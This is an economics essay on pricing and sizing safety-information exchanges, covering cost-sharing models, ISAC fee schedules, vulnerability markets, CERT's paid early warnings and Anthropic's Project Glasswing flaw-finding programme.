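*Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah 2000) models firms whose information sharing makes leaks to outsiders more likely. A group that covers most of its industry shares more readily, because fewer outsiders can profit from a leak. If leaks are modest and get somewhat worse, members admit more firms, but if leaks are severe, they stop sharing and the group shrinks. An exchange that faces leaks can therefore sometimes do better by admitting a firm likely to benefit from them than by tightening security.

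Research ventures rarely include everyone. Atallah cites a 1986 study of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which covered its whole industry. Some firms may have stayed out by choice, because they used different technology or expected to benefit without paying. In Yi's *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (1998), when outsiders learn a good deal from members' research, a coalition of all the firms is best for society but seldom forms, whether or not members can refuse applicants.

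### What the models leave out

The coverage formula treats all flaws as equally serious and equally hard to find, but one flaw might cause most of the harm, and a small specialist firm might be the only one able to find it. Members who judged that firm by how many reports it made would turn it away.

The formula also leaves out timing, so a flaw counts as known whether the report arrives before an attack or a month after it. If members mainly want early warning, a few firms that report within hours may be worth more than a larger group that eventually finds everything.

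In the formula, each member contributes the same amount however many others are reading. Suppose instead that members of a twelve-firm exchange pass on only half of the flaws they find, while members of a four-firm exchange pass on all of theirs. With the other figures as before, each of the four gains 37.0 and each of the twelve gains 35.3, even though the larger group finds far more flaws in total. Models of joint product development have a similar trade-off. In simulations, Bourreau, Doğan and Manant (2010), in *Size of RJVs and Degree of Cooperation in Product Development*, found that larger ventures on average cooperated on less when either their size or their scope was fixed in advance. When the firms chose both together, larger ventures cooperated on more. Growth may therefore reduce candour less when members can also decide what the exchange covers.

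The research models also leave out accidents that harm strangers. Counting them could make the gap between the best size for members and the best size for society much wider than in Falvey and colleagues' simulations.

The usual tests of stability also assume that a firm looks only one step ahead. In the leaky exchange described above, a member of a group of seven would gain 49.4 if it left and 48.1 if it stayed. But its departure would give another member a reason to leave, and with only five members left, the first firm's gain would fall to 46.6. A firm that foresaw this would stay, so an exchange of seven could hold together even though it fails the internal test.

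## How to charge for membership

An exchange has to pay the people who check its reports and run its secure channels. Even if it can keep out every firm that doesn't pay, a high fee turns away firms that could have used the information at almost no extra cost to the exchange, and a low fee may not cover the wages.

### The efficient toll

In 1976 the economist Eitan Berglas extended Buchanan's model to clubs whose members decide how often to use the shared good. A firm with free use of the shared blast chamber ignores the delay that its tests cause for others, and the efficient toll makes it pay for that delay. Let w be the wear that one more use causes, g the loss that it imposes on each member through crowding, and s the number of members. Then:

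toll = w + s × g

Members then use the good only when a use is worth at least as much to them as it costs the whole club. Berglas's sum includes the user's own delay because he assumed that each member takes the length of the queue as given. Everyone pays the same toll per use, so heavy users pay more in total.

The chamber costs 3600 a year. Suppose each firm runs 20 tests a year and each test costs every member 5 in longer waits. Wear on the chamber is negligible.

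| Firms | Toll per test | Total raised by tolls | Left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 30 | 3,600 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 10,000 | None (6,400 over) |

With six firms, the best size, the tolls exactly cover the cost. With ten, the surplus would easily pay for a second chamber. With four, the tolls fall short, so each firm also pays a membership fee of 500. Economists call a toll combined with a fixed fee a two-part tariff. Commuter railways often need one even at their best size, because a larger network costs less per passenger and efficient tolls then don't cover the full cost.

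Reading a report wears nothing out and delays nobody, so w and g are both zero, and so is the toll. An exchange's costs are nearly all fixed, and a membership fee or a subsidy has to cover them in full. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, proved more generally that when the cost per member falls as a group grows, a price equal to the cost of serving one more member can't cover the total cost.

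Leaks are a partial exception. If sending a report to one more member adds a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the club 200, the efficient toll for that report is 2. Loss of candour depends on who belongs rather than on how much they read, so any charge for it should be part of the joining fee.

### Five firms and a bill of 60

Suppose that running an exchange costs 60 a year and that five firms value membership at 40, 25, 15, 10 and 5. The total is 95, so the exchange is worth running. Another reader costs nothing, so all five firms should belong. But if the members split the bill equally, they drop out one after another:

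| Members | Equal share | Members willing to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 |

No single fee would work. The one that raises most is 25, which two firms would pay, and that brings in only 50.

Charging each firm in proportion to what membership is worth to it solves the problem. Each firm pays 60/95 of that value, which comes to 25.3, 15.8, 9.5, 6.3 and 3.2. All five join, and each keeps the remaining 37% as a gain.

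A subsidy can also make equal shares work. A grant of 10 would leave 50 to pay, and two firms would pay 25 each. A grant of 20 would bring in four firms at 10 each, and a grant of 35 would bring in all five at 5 each. Adding the fifth firm costs the sponsor another 15, though that firm gains information worth only 5. Most of the extra money goes to firms that would have joined anyway, so a sponsor with little to spend may reasonably stop at four.

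### Why firms hide what membership is worth

Proportional fees require someone to know how much each firm values membership, and the firms have good reason to understate it. If the firm that values membership at 40 claims it is worth only 10, the reported total falls to 65 and that firm's fee drops from 25.3 to 9.2. The other firms pay more but still gain, so the exchange survives. If the second firm then also claims 10, the reported total is 50, which is less than the bill, and the exchange never opens.

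Exclusion makes firms less tempted to understate how much they value membership, because a firm that claims too low a value may be left out. Dearden describes earlier results by Rob, and by Mailath and Postlewaite, on groups that can't exclude anyone. If the members of such a group contribute voluntarily and must cover the cost between them, the chance that the group provides the good falls towards zero as it grows.

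Exclusion solves only part of the problem. The threat works only if the group sometimes carries it out, which wastes value when the excluded firm would have cost nothing to serve. Dearden proved that when only each firm knows how much it values membership, no voluntary scheme that covers its own costs can achieve the full possible gain.

He then examined a simple scheme that resembles an auction. A coordinator publishes the equal share for each possible number of members (60, 30, 20, 15 or 12 in the example). Each firm names the smallest membership at which it would pay, and the coordinator forms the largest group whose members all accept their share. A firm gains nothing by lying, because its fee depends only on how many members there are. A firm that overstates its value may have to pay more than membership is worth to it, and one that understates its value may lose a place it wanted.

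This scheme makes firms answer honestly, but the five firms in the example still form no exchange and forgo a total gain of 35. The scheme works better in larger industries. With two firms of each kind, the price would start at 6 each, the two firms that value membership at 5 would leave, and the remaining eight would pay 7.5 each. With three of each kind, all fifteen would join at 4 each. Dearden proved that when the cost is fixed, the chance that any given firm is left out shrinks to zero as the group grows.

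He also calculated how the scheme performs for two people who each value the good at somewhere between 0 and 1. When the good cost 0.2, equal shares achieved 99.8% of the gain from the best scheme that people would join voluntarily and answer honestly. When it cost 1, equal shares achieved 89% of that gain, and even the best scheme captured only 84% of what the pair could have gained had they known each other's values. The loss is therefore largest when the group is small and the cost is high relative to what members will pay.

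Splitting the service into levels recovers some of the loss. Under the serial cost sharing that Hervé Moulin studied in 1994, everyone who wants at least the first level shares its cost equally, and only those who want more share the cost of the next. Suppose basic alerts cost 20 and detailed analysis costs another 40, and each of the five firms gets half its value from the alerts and half from the analysis. No firm would buy the analysis, but four would buy the alerts at 5 each, for a combined gain of 25. That recovers most of the 35 that the firms lost with a single package.

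Peter Norman showed in 2004 that, for large groups, the simple scheme of supplying a fixed amount and charging a fixed fee for access does almost as well as any scheme could. If the supplier can tell different kinds of user apart, it should charge each kind its own fee. Dearden reached a similar conclusion and gave a rule for setting the fees, known as Ramsey pricing. The supplier raises prices furthest above cost for the groups in which a higher price drives away the fewest members. If the supplier announces a fee in advance, too few firms may accept it, leaving a deficit. Equal shares never leave a deficit, because the coordinator sets them after counting who will pay.

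### Fees that rise with a firm's size

Real exchanges cannot observe how much each firm values membership, but they can observe its revenue or assets. In the five-firm example, suppose the two firms that value membership most are large and the rest are small. If large firms pay 22.5 and small ones pay 5, the fees raise 60 and all five firms join. The scheme depends on size being a good guide to value. If the firm that values membership at 15 were also large, it would refuse to pay 22.5, and the other two large firms would have to pay 25 each to keep the exchange open.

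The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which American financial firms set up in 1999 to exchange warnings about cyber attacks, has charged by membership level for over two decades. In December 2003 it had a free basic level and three others costing $750, $10,000 and $50,000 a year, according to the US Treasury's *Announcement of the Next Generation Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center* (2003). The Treasury also paid a one-time $2 million to turn a service used by about 80 institutions into one that could serve all 30,000 in the sector, and expected fees alone to fund the centre by the end of 2005.

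Weiss reports that by early 2015 the top membership level cost $49,950 and the bottom one was still free. Even with a free level, small firms joined at a lower rate than large ones. He cites a New York State finding that 60% of large banking organisations belonged but only 25% of small ones. Price was probably not the main obstacle for those that stayed out, since a small bank may have nobody with time to read the alerts.

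Since then FS-ISAC has tied its levels more closely to size. According to its *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023), annual dues depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, judged by criteria such as its assets, revenue and clearing customers. There are nine tiers of benefits. All of them receive the same alerts and finished analysis, but the number of logins runs from one in the lowest tier to unlimited in the highest. Only the top four tiers get monthly meetings of security chiefs. They also get automated data feeds, which the next three tiers can buy and the last two cannot get.

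Extra logins cost almost nothing to supply, so the limits on them don't reflect cost. The limits may reduce leaks a little, but they mainly give large firms a reason to buy the membership meant for large firms. Giving every member the same analysis is sensible, since withholding it from small members would save nothing.

Other exchanges publish their prices. Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals, insurers and drug companies, sorted members into nine tiers by revenue in 2024, and CI-ISAC's *Membership* (2026) sets out eight tiers for operators of Australian infrastructure. Both exchanges give every tier the same core benefits.

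| Exchange | Lowest annual fee | Highest annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC, 2003 | Free | $50,000 |
| FS-ISAC, 2015 | Free | $49,950 |
| Health-ISAC, 2024 | $2,400 (revenue under $100 million) | $95,000 (revenue of $100 billion or more) |
| CI-ISAC, 2026 | $1,500 (revenue under $10 million) | $45,000 (revenue over $5 billion) |
| CI-ISAC, planned for 2027 | $2,500 | $75,000 |

The Australian figures are presumably in Australian dollars. CI-ISAC also gives not-for-profit and public health bodies discounts of 15% to 30%.

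In both schedules, fees rise much more slowly than revenue. A health company with revenue of $50 million pays $48 per million dollars of revenue, while one with $100 billion pays about $1. If the value of warnings grows in proportion to a firm's size, small members keep a much smaller share of their gain than large ones and will be the first to leave when fees rise.

### What happened when a subsidy ended

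The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or MS-ISAC, offers American state and local governments a similar service. Federal money, which it began receiving in 2005, let them join for free. In 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency ended a $10 million partnership with MS-ISAC, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). The non-profit that runs MS-ISAC then introduced fees that rise with a member's operating budget. The lowest fee, for members with budgets under $25 million, rose from $995 to $1,495 a year once the remaining federal support expired.

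Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that the centre had 18,574 members on the day the funding ended and 5,618 by mid-June 2026. Of those that remained, 2,895 belonged only because fifteen states had paid for all their local bodies. Split equally, $10 million comes to about $540 for each of the original members and about $1,780 for each of the remaining ones. The same kind of rise in the equal share emptied the five-firm exchange. Tiered fees, bulk purchases by states and discounts for 254 of the smallest members probably kept the centre from losing more members.

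The figures overstate the effect of price. Some states had already passed their budgets for the year, and some of those that left had seldom used the service. Kentucky, for instance, reviewed its security programmes and decided that membership was poor value. Other departures seem more wasteful. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, which cut off nearly 500 local bodies. The centre's chief executive says that the information it receives is as good as before, and the network of sensors and security software that supplies it has shrunk only slightly. If so, most of the members that left had cost the pool very little.

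The centre limits the harm of excluding non-members by publishing information after a delay. Its analysts' public reports appear about two weeks after members receive them, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* (2025), and security advisories typically appear within 72 hours. Members therefore pay mainly to know sooner, and a town that can't afford the fee still learns eventually. Like the Linux distributors' embargo, this works for dangers that will still matter in two weeks, but it is little help against an attack already spreading.

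A government could also subsidise members rather than the exchange. A bill in the US Congress in 2014 would have given companies a tax credit for the full cost of joining such centres, but it never received a hearing. Because taxpayers would have covered the whole fee, members would have had little reason to object if the centres raised it.

### Fees below zero

The efficient charge for joining equals the harm a newcomer does to the other members minus the benefit it brings them. When the benefit exceeds the harm, the charge is negative and the members should pay the newcomer. A golf club might pay a champion to play on its course for this reason.

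The coverage example from the discussion of club size shows when such a payment matters. With the same figures, suppose that an eighth firm applies to join seven that each find 30% of the flaws. Ignoring the cost of running the exchange, the gains depend on how many flaws the applicant finds:

| Flaws the applicant finds | Gain to the seven members together | Gain to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
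| 10% | −8.2 | 68.6 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 50.2 |
| 90% | 37.9 | −4.8 |

The weakest applicant should pay 8.2 and would be willing to. The middle one would join without being paid. The best-informed applicant would refuse even free membership, because it already knows nearly everything and leaks from seven other firms would harm it. The members should offer it between 4.8 and 37.9 to join.

Ordinary fee schedules do the opposite, charging the most to large firms, which are often the ones that know most. Weiss notes that in 2014 the exchange for the information technology industry had 33 members, and that Google, Apple and Facebook were not among them. They may have stayed away for many reasons, but a firm with its own large security team has less to learn from such an exchange than its smaller competitors do.

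Paying for contributions is difficult because somebody has to value them. Paying per report would reward volume and add to the noise. Under that scheme, most of the money on the US government's indicator service in 2024 would have gone to one company, whether or not anyone found its indicators useful. If members rated each other's reports instead, rivals would have a reason to give low marks. A fixed payment to a few firms with proven research teams avoids both problems, though it does not reward them for being candid once they have joined.

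### Replacing the fee with insurance

Liu, Zafar and Au (2013) argue in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* that the centre's fees discourage sharing. In their model, each firm divides a fixed security budget between technology and membership, and loses customers' trust if it reveals a breach. When membership is free, either nobody shares or only one firm does, the one with the most to gain relative to the harm from disclosure, and the rest free-ride. When fees and access both rise with assets, large firms can have less reason to share, because they already receive more. When firms pay for the amount of information they request, nobody shares anything, at least under the model's pricing rule.

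These fees are all flawed because none depends on what a member contributes. The obvious remedy, charging less to firms that share more, is difficult because nobody can easily measure how much a firm knows and is withholding. The economist Hal Varian had suggested fining whichever party was best placed to prevent a failure, with the fine equal to the full cost to everyone else. Liu and colleagues reject this for banks because a single fine could run to many millions and would deter firms from joining.

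One proposal is for members to pay an insurance premium instead of a fee. Each premium would equal the average expected loss from security breaches across all members. The exchange would divide the premiums among the members that suffered breaches, in proportion to their losses, so it could never owe more than it had collected.

Suppose six members each expect to lose 100 a year. One of them has repaired a flaw in its own systems, and its report would cut the other five's expected losses by 12 each. Under an ordinary fee, it would gain nothing by sharing the report. Under the insurance plan, sharing the report would cut total expected losses by 60, and so each member's premium by 10. The member will share the report if it values avoiding the embarrassment at less than 10.

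The same pooling weakens each firm's incentive to protect itself. Without insurance, a firm would spend 30 on security to cut its expected loss by 60. Under the plan, that saving is spread over six premiums, so the firm gets back only 10. Liu and colleagues include this effect in their equations, where a firm in a group of n members spends on security only until the last dollar prevents n dollars of losses. They do not consider it as a drawback, but it seems a serious one, particularly for a large exchange.

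Small firms would also pay too much. Suppose half the members are large, with expected losses of 160, and half are small, with expected losses of 40. If sharing cuts all losses by a quarter, the average premium is 75, and small firms would do better alone, with expected losses of 40. Liu and colleagues would have each large firm transfer half the difference in expected losses, here 60, to a small one. Large firms would then pay 135 and small ones 15, and each would be 25 better off than on its own.

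Their simulation followed 100 firms over 120 months. Losses generally fell under the plan, although they were sometimes higher in the first few months because premiums had taken money from security budgets. This is weak support for the plan because the simulation assumes that insured firms share and uninsured ones do not, which is the behaviour the plan is supposed to produce.

A premium that also reflected each firm's own precautions would restore some of the incentive to be careful. The American nuclear industry's mutual insurer does something similar by considering each plant's inspection grades. Insurance already affects the net cost of membership less directly. Insurers consider whether a local government belongs to an exchange such as MS-ISAC, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a town that leaves to save the fee may find it harder to get affordable insurance.

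### Payment in information

Members can also contribute reports instead of money, as the Associated Press's newspapers partly did, or work, as members of the linux-distros list do. A firm that already has a report may find it easy to share, and the pool gets something that money can't buy directly.

Requiring members to contribute information instead of money has its own faults. An exchange with employees still needs some money to pay them. The requirement also burdens honest firms more than evasive ones, which can meet a quota with trivial reports and withhold the embarrassing ones. It excludes small firms that rarely find anything, though warnings might be very useful to them. An exchange could let each firm choose between a fee and a minimum contribution. Firms that know little would mostly pay the fee, and those with active research teams would mostly send reports.

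Any such rule needs a penalty for members that do neither. Weiss observes that the formal centres generally cannot cut off a member that only reads, whereas informal groups can stop inviting it. But an excluded firm's accidents can hurt the whole industry, so it may be better for an exchange to keep sending such a member urgent warnings and withdraw only what it can lose without endangering anyone, such as detailed analysis, a vote or a seat at the meetings.

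## Whether safety information can be sold or rationed

Members who pay a yearly fee buy a year's reports without knowing what will be in them. An exchange could instead sell reports separately, so that each firm paid only for the ones it needed. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why information is hard to sell this way.

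### Arrow's argument

Arrow was writing about inventions, but his reasoning covers any useful information. It has three premises:

- A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it.
- A buyer who has seen it already has it, and so has no need to pay.
- A buyer can copy it for almost nothing, so one sale may be enough to ruin the seller's market.

A confidentiality agreement can help by letting a seller show information before the buyer pays. Arrow thought legal protection would always be partial, because using information productively reveals some of it.

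He expected buyers to judge information by what similar information had been worth in the past. Suppose nine reports in ten are worth 10 to a firm and the tenth is worth 410, an average of 50. A firm that can't tell them apart will pay at most 50 for any report, so at a price of 60 it buys none and misses the one worth 410. A subscription partly solves this problem. Ten reports for a total of 400 are a good purchase even though most of them are nearly worthless, and the extra copies cost the seller nothing.

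### A flaw, a near miss and a failed fix

Software flaws fit Arrow's premises least well. The seller can name the product and version affected, and can break into a test machine in front of the buyer without explaining how. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that a buyer can often know beforehand whether information is relevant. The buyer may still doubt that the seller has it and will hand it over honestly, but the seller's track record helps with both. A software maker that reads reports and then refuses to pay will soon stop receiving them. A buyer that runs the faulty software also has reason to keep quiet until it has a fix. Still, a buyer who hears only that a login page has a flaw knows where to look, and AI tools have made the search easy.

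A near miss is much harder to sell. Almost the entire lesson of Anthropic's trouble in 2026 was that its supplier's test machines had an open internet connection. Any description specific enough to interest a buyer would have given that lesson away, and a vaguer one, such as "something went wrong in our testing", would have given nobody a reason to pay. A firm that has checked its own machines also has little reason to keep the story secret, apart from any promise it made.

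Offering to sell a finding that a safeguard does not work can reveal the finding. A firm that hears that a rival has something to sell about a particular safeguard will immediately suspect that the safeguard fails. If the seller doesn't name the safeguard, the buyer has to list the ones it uses to find out whether the report is relevant, which reveals its defences to a competitor. Arrow's third premise may work in reverse here, because a buyer could easily pass the finding on but may prefer to let its other rivals keep relying on a broken safeguard.

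Selling reports one by one is plausible for flaws, which people do buy and sell, but not for near misses or failed fixes. Firms are likely to share those only as gifts, in return for other reports, or as part of a membership.

### Free to use, costly to find

Since copying information costs almost nothing, Arrow concluded that it should be free to everyone once it exists. On that view, the difficulty of charging for it is an advantage. But if information is free, nobody can earn anything by producing it.

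Suppose that finding a flaw costs 50 and that knowing about it is worth 20 to each of six firms. The search is worth 120 in total, but a firm that searches and publishes the result for free loses 30. It would break even if three of the others paid it 10 each. If the first buyer passes the report to the rest, the finder collects only 10 and loses 20, so it probably won't search again.

Arrow proposed that a government or nonprofit body pay for the search for information, so that the finder's reward wouldn't depend on charging users. He noted that researchers also work for reasons other than money.

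The argument for a reward is weaker for information that firms produce without trying. Arrow himself observed that useful information often arises as a by-product of ordinary business, and near misses are an example. Admitting to a near miss can hurt a firm, so legal protection or anonymity might do more than payment to encourage reporting. Firms also search for flaws in their own products for their own benefit, whether or not anyone else pays.

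People may even put too much effort into finding some information, because part of the gain from knowing something first comes at other people's expense (Hirshleifer 1971). For example, a developer that learned before its rivals that a shared testing supplier was unreliable could book all the capacity of the other suppliers. It would gain only what its rivals lost, so society would not benefit from its learning first.

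### A market in software flaws

The CERT Coordination Center, a publicly funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, traditionally took reports of software flaws from volunteers and published free warnings. In the early 2000s, companies such as iDefense began paying people who found flaws and passing the information to subscribers. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) examines whether software users would be better off with this new system.

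The model has four types of player: a seller of information, an honest finder, a hacker and a large number of software users. One product contains one flaw. The seller first announces a reward for the finder and a subscription fee for users. The finder and the hacker choose how hard to search, and users decide whether to subscribe. If the hacker finds the flaw first, he attacks everyone, including subscribers. If the finder finds it first, the seller warns subscribers in time to protect them.

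Users' losses from an attack would range from almost nothing to very large. Only a third of users will pay the most profitable fee. They are the users with the most to lose, and they would suffer about 70% of all the damage from an attack. The other two-thirds get no warning, although copying it for them would cost nothing.

The seller then has to decide what to do with the flaw once its subscribers are safe. Suppose the finder has a 40% chance of discovering the flaw at some point and the hacker has a 20% chance. If the seller keeps the flaw secret, or publishes it only with proper safeguards, a subscription matters only when the finder discovers the flaw first and the hacker would have discovered it later, which happens 4% of the time. If the seller leaks the flaw, the hacker can attack non-subscribers whenever the finder discovers it first, which happens 36% of the time. A subscription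 is then worth nine times as much, so the seller gains by exposing non-subscribers because others will pay more for protection.

The figures below show the effect on users. They come from the model's formulas and use the values behind some of Kannan and Telang's graphs, where the average user loses 33 in an attack and the worst-hit user loses 100. The calculations assume that nobody finds the flaw without searching for it, so volunteers report nothing.

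| Arrangement | Finder's chance of finding the flaw | Hacker's chance | Average user's loss, including fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free warnings, but no finder to supply them | 0% | 42% | 13.9 |
| Seller that leaks | 56% | 30% | 19.0 |
| Seller that may not leak | 11% | 39% | 12.9 |
| Free warnings, with a publicly paid finder | 45% | 32% | 8.4 |

The leaking seller's reward helps by making the finder search harder, which discourages the hacker because he is less likely to be first. But users lose 7.2 to flaws that the hacker finds first, 4.7 to flaws that the seller leaks, and 7.1 in fees, and they would be better off with no market. Kannan and Telang found that this kind of market beats free warnings only in a narrow range of cases, and that free warnings do better even in those cases once volunteers report enough flaws.

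A ban on leaks makes the seller less harmful, but in this example it also cuts the seller's profit by about 95%. The seller then lowers the finder's reward from 7.9 to 1.7, and the finder barely searches. Users do slightly better than with no market. If volunteers are active enough, free warnings serve users better than even a seller that doesn't leak. Here that happens once the finder and the hacker each have about a 12% chance of coming across the flaw without trying, because the seller then charges users for a warning they would often have received for free.

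The best arrangement combines a reward for the finder with free warnings for everyone. The rewards cost taxpayers 2.4 per user, which brings the total loss to 10.8, still lower than under any other arrangement. Kannan and Telang add that public recognition might work in place of money. Their arrangement is close to Arrow's proposal, though they reached it differently.

The prediction about leaks seems the least secure part of the model. The model's seller deals with a single flaw and never has to persuade a finder or a customer to come back, whereas real sellers do. According to *Private Software Flaw Sales Leave Dangerous Gaps in Security* (Lemos, 2013), the two largest programmes, run by iDefense and HP TippingPoint, had bought 2,392 flaws by 2013 and passed them all to the software makers. Other firms sold working attacks to government agencies and security testers. The consultancy NSS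 Labs estimated that each private group knew of 58 unpublished flaws on average, and that such flaws stayed private for 151 days. People who didn't pay were exposed even if no seller leaked anything to frighten them.

A single seller free to set its own price will leave many users out, even if it behaves honestly. An exchange funded by fees also gains when non-members feel unsafe, so it may be slow to publish warnings that would help them.

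### The paid warnings of 2001

Before iDefense entered the market, CERT had tried something similar. It normally waited about 45 days before publishing a flaw, which gave the software maker time to fix it. Meanwhile, it sent confidential warnings to US government agencies, which gave it $3.5 million a year. In April 2001, CERT and a trade association, the Electronic Industries Alliance, formed the Internet Security Alliance. Companies would pay between $2,500 and $70,000 a year, depending on their revenue, to learn of threats 45 days before the public, as InternetNews's *Groups* (2001) reported. The first to join included NASDAQ and the insurer AIG.

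According to Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions*, members of the alliance paid a membership fee, which didn't go directly to CERT, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The alliance helped to fund CERT, though, so press reports that suggested CERT was selling a subscription were less misleading than they might seem.

The alliance sold early access to warnings that outsiders would have waited 45 days for anyway, so in that narrow sense the sales left them no worse off. Critics still objected, for several reasons.

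Elias Levy (2001), who moderated a mailing list on security flaws, argued that charging $2,500 for advance notice of flaws wouldn't keep attackers out, because anyone with a business name, a post-office box and a website could, at least in theory, buy it. A price keeps out people who can't afford the information or don't value it much, but a criminal may value it more than anyone.

*Shame on Those Charging for Early-Warning Systems*, a column in eWeek, accepted early warnings for those who needed them, such as large internet providers, but not for those who merely paid. It compared the scheme to a health agency that warned hospitals of an epidemic and then also warned rich people with a premium medical plan. Brian Martin, who helped run a hacking information site, doubted that the warnings were worth buying. He told InternetNews that CERT often learned of threats from public mailing lists,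 at the same time as everyone else.

The people who found the flaws objected most strongly. On the Full Disclosure mailing list (2002), one researcher said he wouldn't give CERT his discoveries early because it was known to sell them. Next Generation Security Software, a British firm with eleven employees that had published 49 alerts in 2002, broke with CERT soon afterwards. Its co-founder Mark Litchfield had learned that CERT had told sponsors about six flaws the firm had found before any fix was available. He complained that others were "profiting from our hard work", according to InternetNews's *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* (2003). In an open message to another mailing list, quoted by the Computer Crime Research Center (2003), he called this a betrayal of trust.

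CERT's manager, Jeff Carpenter, replied that the policy had been public for more than two years and that CERT wasn't out to make money. He said that people who ran critical systems were exposed and that it was sometimes right for them to hear first. His argument is a reasonable defence of early warning, but it is weaker as a reason to choose the recipients by who had paid.

The quarrel also exposes a gap in Kannan and Telang's model. They assume that volunteers are equally likely to report what they find whoever receives the report. Litchfield's firm stopped giving its work away because someone else was charging for it. An exchange that sells what its members or outside researchers contribute for free may therefore lose those contributions. Under its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair exists, with exceptions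 for unusual cases.

### What an exchange can ration

Even where the facts themselves are hard to sell, an exchange can limit access to things that go with them. The table shows how far each falls outside Arrow's premises.

| What members get | Cost of serving one more firm | How a firm can judge it beforehand | Can the firm pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | A higher risk of a leak | From past notices | Yes, but its value soon expires |
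| General analysis | Almost nothing | From samples | Yes |
| Analysis of one firm's own systems | Staff time | From past work | It is of little use to others |
| A tool that runs on its owner's computers | Computing time | By trying it | Only the results |
| Answers to questions | The contributor's time | From earlier answers | Partly |

Individual analysis, tools and answers to questions all use up scarce resources each time another firm is served, so an exchange has good reason to charge for them or limit their use. If a contributor can spare ten hours a month for questions, someone has to decide whose to answer first, and it makes sense to start with firms that have the same fault. A tool that stays on its owner's computers is the easiest to control, because the owner can record each use and cut off customers who misuse it.

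An exchange saves almost nothing by withholding general analysis. Early notice is a partial exception. A hundred firms can all have it without harming one another, but only if none of them leaks it, so an exchange that limits early notice should consider a firm's discretion before its ability to pay.

Asking a question also reveals what worries the person who asks. A developer that asks how to stop a particular jailbreak has probably admitted that the jailbreak works on its model. An exchange can reduce this problem by passing on questions without naming the developer.

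### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began rationing access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, because the company feared that attackers would use the model. Under Project Glasswing it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

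Project Glasswing admitted partners according to need. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, announced about 150 more partner organisations in over fifteen countries. A successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. This approach is much closer to what eWeek's columnist wanted than to the alliance of 2001.

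Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a late-May update, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

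Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those it rated serious and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By the time of the update, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Finding flaws had become easy, and the limit was now the time people had to check and repair them.

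Critics have concentrated on this gap. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, compared severity ratings for flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

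The share of 217 in 37,966, or about 0.6%, makes the project look worse than it was, because most of the findings were still waiting for a human check and maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. The ledger also seems to miss repairs. Garrity noted that in September it listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. A later tally in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave 629 confirmed repairs among 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about 12%. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). VulnCheck also sells information about flaws, so it isn't a neutral judge.

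The rise in duplicates is more worrying. Findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that others are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Garrity found at least 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. If honest researchers can find these flaws independently, so can attackers. Early knowledge of a flaw helps only those who can act on it, so Anthropic's findings protect nobody while they wait in the queue.

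The head start was also temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Todd (2026) reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October the company had combined Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals and offered three levels of access.

### When delayed publication serves members and outsiders

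Delayed publication, which MS-ISAC already practises, is a compromise between selling information and giving it away. Suppose an unrepaired fault costs a firm 10 a day in expected accidents, takes 5 days to repair, and would otherwise remain for 300 days.

| When outsiders learn of it | Each member's loss | Each outsider's loss | Advantage of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50 | 50 | 0 |
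| After 10 days | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| After 30 days | 50 | 350 | 300 |
| Never | 50 | 3,000 | 2,950 |

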